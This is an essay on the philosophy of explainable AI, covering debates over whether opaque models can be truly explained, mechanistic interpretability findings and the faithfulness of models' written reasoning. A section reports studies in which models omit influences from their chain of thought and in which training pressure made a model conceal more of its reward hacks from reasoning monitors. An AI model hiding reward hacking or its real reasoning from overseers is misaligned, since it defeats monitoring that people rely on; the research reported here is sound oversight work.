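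Erasmus and colleagues distinguish complexity from irrelevance. Someone who explains why salt dissolved by mentioning that it was "hexed salt" has made the explanation worse, though in their view it may still be an explanation. They think the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. This is doubtful for single decisions. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and the weights on its outgoing connections then contribute nothing to that decision. A complete list of weights would include these. On Strevens's view, an explanation must leave out whatever made no difference, so it would still have to be extracted from the list.

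The thesis also does not show that any network is explainable. The thesis is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it is, so someone has to supply an explanation first. Erasmus and colleagues try to do this for an 18-layer network that rates breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use it agreed with radiologists 90% of the time across four categories of density.

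Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), that it is either trivial or false to say such networks are scientifically explainable. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means the causes, entities or states that produced a prediction, whether or not anyone knows them, because every prediction has them. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of them.

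The charge that Erasmus and colleagues' claim is trivial is mistaken. The claim that opaque models can be explained would be trivial if it meant only that their outputs have causes, but Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected that reading because people who call for explainable AI want more than the existence of causes. They were talking about explanations that scientists give. It is harder to say whether the claim is false, and Páez argues that it is, taking one model of explanation at a time.

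### Four models of explanation

On Hempel's *deductive-nomological* model, an explanation is a valid deduction of the fact to be explained from true premises, at least one of which is a law. The magnet explanation fits this pattern. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues take as premises the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers encoding the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The rating then follows by calculation. Páez objects that a list of weights is not a law, because Hempel wanted laws to be general and ruled out summaries of particular facts, and the list describes one custom-made artefact. This is a fair reading of Hempel, but it conflicts with another of Páez's objections. Páez also argues that the four models cannot explain a network as a whole, because a network accepts infinitely many inputs and is therefore "akin to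 a law of nature".

Hempel's *inductive-statistical* model covers events that the explanans makes only probable. For example, a BRCA1 mutation helps to explain why a patient has breast cancer because it raises the probability of the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's model to explain why the network's ratings are usually accurate, citing the network's training procedure and data. Páez rightly points out that this changes the explanandum from a single rating to the accuracy of the whole system. Telling a woman that the network usually agrees with radiologists does not explain why it rated her tissue as dense.

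Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* model explains an event by the physical processes and interactions that led to it. For example, two sound waves cancel each other because one is the inverse of the other and they interfere. Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of a neural network's layers as processes and the signals between units as interactions. Páez replies that this talk of causes is only an analogy, since a network is a mathematical structure that transmits numbers, not physical quantities such as energy. The computer's circuits involve real causes, but Páez sees no way to match them to the mathematical operations.

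*New mechanist* accounts explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it. A biology textbook does this when it shows how ribosomes and messenger RNA make a protein. In the network, the entities are units and layers, and the activities are receiving and sending signals. Erasmus and colleagues think one could also describe the hardware this way, but see no need to unless the ratings turn out to depend on it. Páez again replies that a network contains no genuine mechanism.

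Both of these replies about causes are weak. A stored weight is a physical state of a computer's memory, and changing it can change the output. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal activity and got different moves, they were intervening on a running machine. Engineers also build chips so that physical states correspond reliably to numbers, because programs would not give consistent results otherwise.

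More importantly, the objections about laws and causes don't depend on opacity. The invented lender's score of income times credit history is not a law of nature, and it is just as mathematical as a neural network. If the objections show that nobody can explain the network's rating, they also show that nobody can explain a refusal that can be checked by multiplying 2 by 3. They may be good objections to using these models of explanation for computer programs in general, but they don't support a premise about opaque models in particular.

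Erasmus and Brunet also defend the indefeasibility thesis for a fifth model, on which explaining means giving a unified account of many phenomena. Páez thinks James Woodward's account would have been a more natural choice than the causal models. For Woodward, a successful explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* examines two attempts to apply Woodward's account, one by David Watson and Luciano Floridi and the other by Stefan Buijsman. It concludes that they make progress on how an algorithm produces its output but fall short on questions about why.

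### Reading the weights

In 2019, Páez supported step 2 partly by describing many opaque models as stochastic, because chance affects data selection, training and evaluation. But randomness in setting a network's weights does not make its later decisions random. The lender could have chosen its pass mark by rolling dice and still applied it to everyone in the same way. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez accepts that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, but they choose from probabilities that the network has calculated, and an engineer can record the random numbers the program used.

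Páez's later argument relies on a different claim, that "there is no direct access to the hidden layers", so nobody can verify the weights or tell whether a description of them is true. This is right for an outsider who can only submit inputs and read outputs, but false for anyone who has the model itself. A trained network is stored as a file of numbers, and its owner can print any weight in any layer, including the hidden layers, which are called "hidden" only because they come between the input and the output. The owner can also record what each unit does with a particular mammogram and redo the arithmetic.

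Páez also appeals to the *identifiability problem*. A model is identifiable if enough training data can rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks often are not. For example, suppose a hidden unit in one network multiplies an applicant's income by 2 and the output unit multiplies the result by 3, while another network has the two weights swapped. Both networks multiply income by 6, so no data could tell them apart.

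An auditor who had only the inputs and outputs could not tell which network produced the 12. But the lender has installed one of the two, and can open its file and see that the weights are 2 and then 3. Non-identifiability limits what people can infer about weights from data, but people with access to a model already in use can still read its weights directly.

Training can also produce any of several networks that are about equally accurate but disagree about some applicants. This is a good reason to ask whether the lender picked the right one, but the lender still knows which one it picked. A true description of that model is stored on the lender's server. Páez concedes that such a description exists, but places it in "Popper's World 3, forever inaccessible to human subjects". World 3 was Karl Popper's name for the realm of abstract things such as theories and proofs.

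Páez's remaining point is better. In a linear model, one can consider the effect of each input separately, but in a network that effect depends on the other inputs, through many layers. A person who can see all the weights may not know how any of them relates to the original inputs. But interaction alone does not prevent explanation. The lender's score is not linear either, since the effect of extra income depends on the applicant's history, yet anyone who knows the formula can explain every refusal. Large networks are hard to explain because they contain far more interactions than a person can follow.

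Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, deny step 2. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, whether anyone can truthfully explain a given network's decisions depends on what researchers find inside it, and no general argument about opacity can settle the matter in advance.

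### True but too complex

Step 2 can be repaired to say that a true account of an opaque model's decision is available, at least to whoever holds the model, but is too complex for anyone to grasp. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this problem. A full specification of the model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but no person could comprehend it, while an explanation that people can understand will be only approximately correct.

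This version supports much of what Páez wants. If people have the truth and still cannot use it, they lack understanding, and XAI should try to provide it. Erasmus and colleagues agree. They conclude that neural networks can be explained and that the difficulty is in understanding the explanations. They define *interpretation* as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and count LIME and surrogate trees as ways of doing this. In practice, then, the two sides recommend much the same work.

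However, the repaired premise removes Páez's main reason for relaxing factivity, which was that many machine-learning models make it impossible to satisfy. A lender that has the true account of its own model needs another reason to give people a false one.

A model's complexity does not seem to prevent it from being explained, because an explanation can leave things out without getting them wrong. For example, "The lender refuses everyone with no credit history" leaves out nearly everything about the lender's score but can be exactly true. Mattioli and colleagues, however, think that simplifying makes an explanation inexact, and Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as saying that a completely faithful explanation would just be the original model.

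Erasmus and colleagues give a similar example from physics. Newton's law of gravitation covers every pair of bodies, but someone who cares only about the earth can use a simpler rule about the earth's pull without losing accuracy within that narrower range. In the same way, the score of any applicant with three years of history is three times their income. That rule is exact, whereas LIME's line for the refused applicant is an approximation that goes wrong once both inputs change. For someone with an income of 3 and four years of history, it gives 11 when the true score is 12.

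In a real network with millions of weights, perhaps every statement that is both simple and exactly true is too narrow to be useful, and a slightly false surrogate is the best that anyone can offer. This would be a reason to relax factivity, but someone would have to show that it holds for the model in question. Anyone with access to the original model can also check the surrogate by running both on new cases and counting how often they disagree. *Put it to the Test* argues that the outputs of XAI methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when they form part of a research process, and that to do so they should likewise be testable.

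### Explanation defined by way of understanding

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez would rather replace the term "explainable AI" with a label such as "understandable AI". Other philosophers keep the word "explanation" and define it in terms of understanding.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, regard an explanation as an act of communication. They define something as explainable by an explainer to an audience to the extent that the explainer can convey information that enables the audience to draw the inferences they need for the purposes of the conversation. Explainability therefore always depends on the explainer, the audience and the purpose. A man who says he understands his fridge may mean only that he knows how to keep food cold in it. When it breaks and he needs to repair it, he will say he does not understand it.

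In Nyrup and Robinson's view, whether a model is explainable depends on the purposes of the people discussing the explanation, which its audience may not share. A regulator can therefore claim that a lender's model is not explainable to applicants because they cannot use the explanation to contest a refusal, even if few applicants have thought of doing so. Nyrup and Robinson see this as an advantage because it makes disagreements about what people should be able to do explicit.

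Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model used at a military hospital in Beijing. It predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months, and was right in 88% of cases in an external test. The model is a linear function of only nine inputs, taken from brain scans and clinical details. Neuroscientists can easily compare it with earlier research, so Nyrup and Robinson call it highly explainable for that purpose.

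A doctor deciding whether to adopt the model at a hospital with different patients is in a worse position. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity the model relies on, and neuroscientists do not know enough about these effects to say whether the predictions would still hold. The same simple model is therefore not fully explainable for this purpose. Complexity is only one of the five obstacles to explanation that Nyrup and Robinson list. The others are secrecy, unfamiliar technical language, features that do not correspond to any concept people use, and, as in this case, gaps in what anyone knows about the subject.

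The definition does not require an explanation to be true. Suppose the family of a coma patient ask why a model predicts that the patient will not recover, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that if the family believe in astrology, the positions of the stars could be a good explanation. They reply that people nearly always have other purposes too, including accuracy, and that anyone who sets accuracy aside can be criticised for manipulating the family. This is reasonable, but it makes the case against the astrological story a moral one. It would be simpler to say that the stars do not explain the prediction because they had nothing to do with it.

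Fleisher can say this. On his account, an explanation consists of information about the causal patterns relevant to why something happened, and a person understands why it happened if they accept this information and are able to use it. He then defines three of the field's contested terms:

- A model is *interpretable* for a stakeholder if and only if the stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
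- A model is *transparent* to a stakeholder under exactly the same condition.
- A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if an XAI method comes with it and supplies an explanation from which that person could understand why the model decided as it did.

These definitions treat Burrell's three sources of opacity as three ways in which a person can fail to understand a model. Oddly, though, the definition of "explainable" implies that a model can stop being explainable when it becomes simple enough to explain without help. The lender's formula comes with no XAI method, because the lender's analysts do not need one, so the definition, read strictly, makes the formula not explainable to them. Fleisher is following the field's usage, in which "explainable" mostly refers to post hoc methods.

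Fleisher's approach is better for judging what a lender tells its customers, because it ties explanation to what produced the decision. Nyrup and Robinson's is more useful earlier, when people are still deciding what an explanation is for. A team could use both by first settling who needs to make which inferences, then supporting those inferences only with information about real causal patterns.

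### What is left of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Páez says nobody can explain an opaque decision, Erasmus and colleagues say the model's weights explain it, and Nyrup and Robinson say whether it can be explained depends on the audience. All of them would agree that a doctor who receives a printout of a network's weights does not understand the network's rating, and that XAI should address this. Páez even says that whether one calls the various paths to understanding "explanations" is "largely irrelevant".

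Computer scientists had also connected the two ideas independently of this debate. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) compared the field's definitions and found that understandability was the most essential concept in all of them. In *From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) to Understandable Artificial Intelligence (uAI)*, Abbass, Crockett and colleagues (2024) call explainable AI a trap because some researchers have come to treat it as an end when it is only a means. A new label could help correct that but would not make the goal much clearer. Longo and colleagues note that philosophers have at least three approaches to what understanding is and no consensus about which suits AI.

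The requirement that an explanation be true is more substantial, because a false explanation can still appear to give people understanding. Suppose a lender's model relies mainly on applicants' postcodes, but the lender tells those it refuses that their income was too low. People find this explanation clear, and because income and postcode tend to go together, they can use it to predict most of the model's decisions. A researcher who tested their understanding with typical cases would rate the explanation highly.

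*The Right to Explanation in AI* lists four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of them are that the recipient should understand an explanation and that the explanation should accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. An organisation that follows both can reject the explanation based on income without testing any applicants. If it measured only understanding, it would have to think of including applicants whose income doesn't match what their postcode suggests, such as someone well paid from a poor district.

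Páez would not defend the lender either, and says that interpretative models must be as faithful as possible to the original and open about their limitations. But Páez also wants to balance fidelity against how easily people can follow the model, so an explanation can make up for being less accurate by being clearer. Treating fidelity and ease of understanding as two separate requirements would rule out that trade-off.

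The dispute about step 2 also affects which research is worth doing. If nobody could verify what happens in a network's hidden layers, there would be little point in studying them, and surrogate models would be the obvious thing to work on. If the owner can read every weight and the only difficulty is that there are too many, researchers who find some order among the weights could make a true explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

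## What access to a model's internal workings provides

The owner of a neural network can read all its weights, but reading them explains very little on its own, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out why the arithmetic inside a network produces the behaviour people see.

### Finding parts and testing them

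Researchers first look for parts of a network that seem to have a particular function. They then form a hypothesis about what each part does and which other parts it influences. Finally, they change a part and check whether the output changes as predicted. This last step is essential because a part might, for example, be active whenever Texas is relevant to a question and still have no effect on the answer.

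A network's individual units, its *neurons*, are the obvious parts to interpret, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron. Researchers have therefore trained additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word, a place or a step in an argument. A *circuit* is a group of neurons or features that work together on a task.

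Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. With the tools from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a "replacement model" that approximates the original using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, discarded those that made little difference and grouped the rest by hand.

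For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers' diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state to find the capital, although it also used a shortcut that skipped this step.

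The replacement model is a surrogate, so like LIME or a decision tree, it can misrepresent the original model. Where the two don't match, the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. The diagrams are therefore only hypotheses about Claude, and the evidence for them comes from interventions on Claude itself.

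### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the sum 36 + 59, it answered 95. To find out what each feature involved did, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active.

The model used two routes in parallel. One produced a rough estimate, in which a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated another for sums near 92. The other computed only the last digit, and there a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five leaves only one possible answer. Here that is 95, which is three away from 92, while 85 is seven away.

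The same last-digit feature was active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer was again 36 + 59, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

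They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the researchers' diagram for this longer exchange showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed.

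Someone who believed the model's schoolbook description would expect the wrong mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes a sum ten too small, and can only happen when there is something to carry. A bad estimate could make the answer ten too small or ten too large in any sum, even one with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 45. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps a person answer what-if questions that they would get wrong if they relied on the description. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski identify understanding with this kind of ability.

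This example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in the successful cases, their explanations captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and people can feel satisfied with a false explanation. The change from 1995 to 1998 is better evidence because the prediction could have failed.

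### Whether neurons are readable after all

Researchers need a replacement model only if they cannot interpret the neurons directly. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as learned features do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition.

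The most famous piece of evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says it responds to a V shape found in both. In language models, one use of a neuron can also develop from another during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think its uses were unrelated.

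In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from newer models and better tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figures also depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one considers a single job.

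The essay attracted enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. There is no agreed way to measure this percentage, but a person could know what most of a model's neurons detect without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

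Two studies in November tested some of Cammarata's ideas. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

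In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given the descriptions, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activity, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

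Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in one model increased its prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token (a word or part of a word) when allowed the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Anyone trying to follow a particular decision has to deal with all of those neurons, even if each one is easy to label.

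Connections are also hard to interpret, because some weights join parts of a network that never act together. This complicates the hope, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), of reading a network like a computer program, using weights that mean the same thing in every context. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. A person who read them off a list would wrongly conclude that one feature influences another.

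Researchers can also see patterns where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the analysis, though standard, had not corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. By this standard, a convincing label for a neuron is weak evidence until someone has shown that the same procedure does not produce equally convincing labels for a random network.

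### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is in ordinary language, so a doctor or a loan officer could read it, and this seems to make a model's workings much easier to see. But the addition example shows that a model can describe a method it did not use. Anthropic tested how often reasoning models also leave out things that influenced them.

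In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

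Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training signal had affected the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

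If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions.

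Developers may apply this pressure without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that assigned rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

Written reasoning is still useful. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, and a reader would have caught many of them. But it is better to treat this reasoning as testimony, which may be honest, mistaken or incomplete, than as a view of the model's process. It may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.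 Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Complete access without understanding

People can have every fact about a system's parts and still not understand it. A very small network is enough to show this. Suppose the lender computes its score with two hidden units that square their inputs. One adds income and history before squaring, and the other subtracts history from income before squaring. The output is a quarter of the difference between the two results:

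$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{income} + \text{history})^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{income} - \text{history})^2$$

For the refused applicant, with an income of 2 and a history of 3, the network computes 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. It has only six weights: 1, 1, 1, −1, ¼ and −¼. A person who knows all six may still not notice that the network multiplies income by history.

That person might say that the lender rewards a high total and penalises an imbalance between income and history. This is as accurate as saying that the lender multiplies the two, and anyone could use it to calculate every score. But it is much easier to see from the multiplication description that applicants with no history always score zero, so only that description passes de Regt's test of letting people recognise consequences without exact calculation.

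Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar with a real device in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games. Engineers already understood the chip, and Jonas and Kording had a complete map of its transistors and could record what each one did. They analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

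The methods found patterns in the chip's activity but did not reveal how it processes information, which an engineering textbook can explain. For example, disabling transistors one at a time identified some that stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not the other games. It would be wrong to call these *Donkey Kong* transistors, because transistors carry out small general operations that a particular game may happen to need.

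An experimenter could misread the lender's network in the same way. With the subtracting unit disabled, the refused applicant scores 6.25, still below the pass mark of 10. But the score of someone with an income of 10,000 and nine years of credit history rises from 9 to 25, and that person gets the loan. The experimenter might conclude that the unit's function is to detect poor people with long credit histories.

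These cases show that neither complete data nor the ability to intervene guarantees understanding. Knowing the mechanism is still useful, since engineers understand the 6502 by knowing how its parts are organised. Mechanistic interpretability has also moved beyond breaking parts to see what stops working. Replacing one feature with another and correctly predicting that 1995 will become 1998 is a much more demanding test.

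Some philosophers think people need to know how a model works internally. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that most XAI methods divide a model's behaviour into pieces and explain each separately, which does not reveal how the system works as a whole. They think safety requires knowledge of the whole, and that researchers should seek it as biologists do, by combining many methods to find out how a system's parts are organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise want explanations that describe causal mechanisms inside the model and that experiments could prove wrong.

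Páez thinks a true explanation of an opaque model is usually unavailable, and would not make understanding depend on having one. The case for knowing a model's mechanism is most persuasive when the model may face untested situations, because knowing how a system works is often the only basis for predicting what it will do there. The case is less persuasive for the refused applicant, who can plan the next five years without knowing which method the lender's computer uses to calculate its result. Kästner and Crook's argument concerns the safety of whole systems, so it does not imply that everyone affected by a model needs to know its mechanism.

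Their view also assumes that people can grasp the mechanism once researchers have found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a similar assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. They acknowledge that it is a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

### Complete mechanisms or practical results

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model can take up a terabyte, and they think it may be impossible to compress an explanation of it into something a person can hold in mind. They would rather study how a model represents things at a higher level than examine individual neurons and circuits.

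This is a good argument against expecting a complete account that one person can grasp. It does not rule out accounts of particular behaviours, since the two routes for addition can be described in a paragraph. Biologists also understand a good deal about cells, though no one can describe every molecule in one.

Some researchers who do this work have also changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in real settings, including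 by attacking other people's computers, and investigators want to know why.

Like Páez's, this change judges methods by their use, but a method can be useful without helping anyone understand. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that cared only about catching harmful text would choose a trained classifier, even if nobody knew how it worked.

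Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check that it can no longer answer questions about the subject. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been through this process for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The usual behavioural tests would miss this because the model still fails the questions. Its developers would then be mistaken about what it could do if someone found a way to bring the knowledge back.

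## What is understood: a decision, a model, its function or the world

Several people could truthfully say they understand the lender's model and mean different things. The refused applicant may know why they scored 6, while an analyst knows how the model scores everyone. A customer may know only that the lender uses the score to pick people who will repay. An economist may study the model to learn why some borrowers fail to repay, which is a question about borrowers rather than the model.

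The applicant has what philosophers call *understanding-why*, which concerns one fact. The analyst has *objectual understanding*, which concerns a whole system or subject and how its parts depend on one another.

Psychologists make a different distinction, which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate with an alarm clock in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. Someone with a *mechanistic* understanding knows that the clock beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source. Someone with a *functional* understanding knows that it beeps to wake its owner, and can set it without knowing whether its parts are electronic or pneumatic.

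Ignoring the mechanism can be an advantage. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. A wall stops the filings from reaching a magnet, but Romeo will climb over it or find another way to Juliet, so we can better predict where he will end up from his goal than from his muscle movements. Similarly, the lender's score is the same whether a computer multiplies income by history or combines two squares, so someone who only wants to know how the score varies can ignore the difference.

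Páez uses "functional" both for a model's purpose and for the way its decisions vary with its inputs, but a person can know one without the other. From LIME's slopes of 3 and 2, the applicant can learn how the score varies near their case, but not what the score is for. According to Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, people who know what a thing is for can judge whether it serves that purpose well. Nobody could judge from the slopes whether the lender's score predicts repayment well.

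Páez concludes that functional understanding seems to be a different kind of understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are more cautious. They think the evidence shows that functional and mechanistic understanding have different objects, but this doesn't establish that they differ in kind, since knowledge of statistics and knowledge of geometry also have different objects without being different kinds of knowledge. They offer only tentative arguments for a difference in kind.

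Other researchers classify understanding by what it enables people to do. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something, and say that each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song "99 Bottles". A beginner with shallow enabledness can make it start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness can rearrange the program so that it no longer prints "1 bottles".

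### From one decision to the whole model

Páez argues that nobody can understand a decision without understanding something of the model that made it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand why something happened, a person must be able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. Answering them depends largely on understanding the system it belongs to.
3. So understanding a decision is a local form of understanding the model.
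4. People can understand an opaque model only through a surrogate.
5. So post hoc explanations of decisions need surrogate models.

Páez returns to global warming to support step 2. To predict how an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883 would affect temperatures, someone must know something about the atmosphere's structure and chemistry, not just what causes the warming.

This seems right, but the knowledge required can be slight. Suppose an applicant knows only that the rule for people with three years of history is three times income. She can say what would have happened at any other income, but may know nothing about how the lender treats people with longer histories. A person can therefore understand one decision fairly well while barely understanding most of the model.

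Step 4 is more doubtful. The lender's analyst understands the formula without a surrogate, and some researchers now interpret a network's neurons directly. It is also unclear how surrogates differ from the methods that Páez considers merely functional. Páez says LIME offers functional explanations, but LIME produces linear approximations, which Páez lists among the most widely used surrogates. TREPAN builds its decision trees from a network's inputs and outputs, so if studying inputs and outputs can provide only functional understanding, these trees cannot provide more.

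The tree's real advantage is that people can use the same one to answer questions about many applicants, but it does not show them how the original model works.

### Whether the cause has to be the real one

Most epistemologists think understanding-why requires truth. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes vandals burned down their house when faulty wiring caused the fire. This person does not understand why the house burned down. Some epistemologists allow a person's objectual understanding to include falsehoods.

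Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that this prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse. An economist may likewise explain a rise in inflation with a model that cannot be literally true. Páez concludes that understanding-why clearly requires truth only in simple cases, and that machine learning is not one of them.

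The homeowner is wrong about the cause, whereas the engineer may be right that a corroded joint gave way, but uses a slightly false theory to calculate how much load it could bear. For something falling at 30 metres a second, special relativity corrects that theory by less than one part in a hundred trillion. If the engineer blamed the wind when the joint was at fault, they would not understand the collapse, however good their physics was.

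So the bridge example shows that someone can understand why something happened despite errors that don't affect the answer, but not that they can do so while mistaken about the cause. An applicant who blames their income when the lender rejected them for their postcode is in the same position as the homeowner. An applicant who relies on LIME's linear approximation is closer to the engineer, at least for cases similar to their own. How far a surrogate may depart from the truth depends partly on what people use it for.

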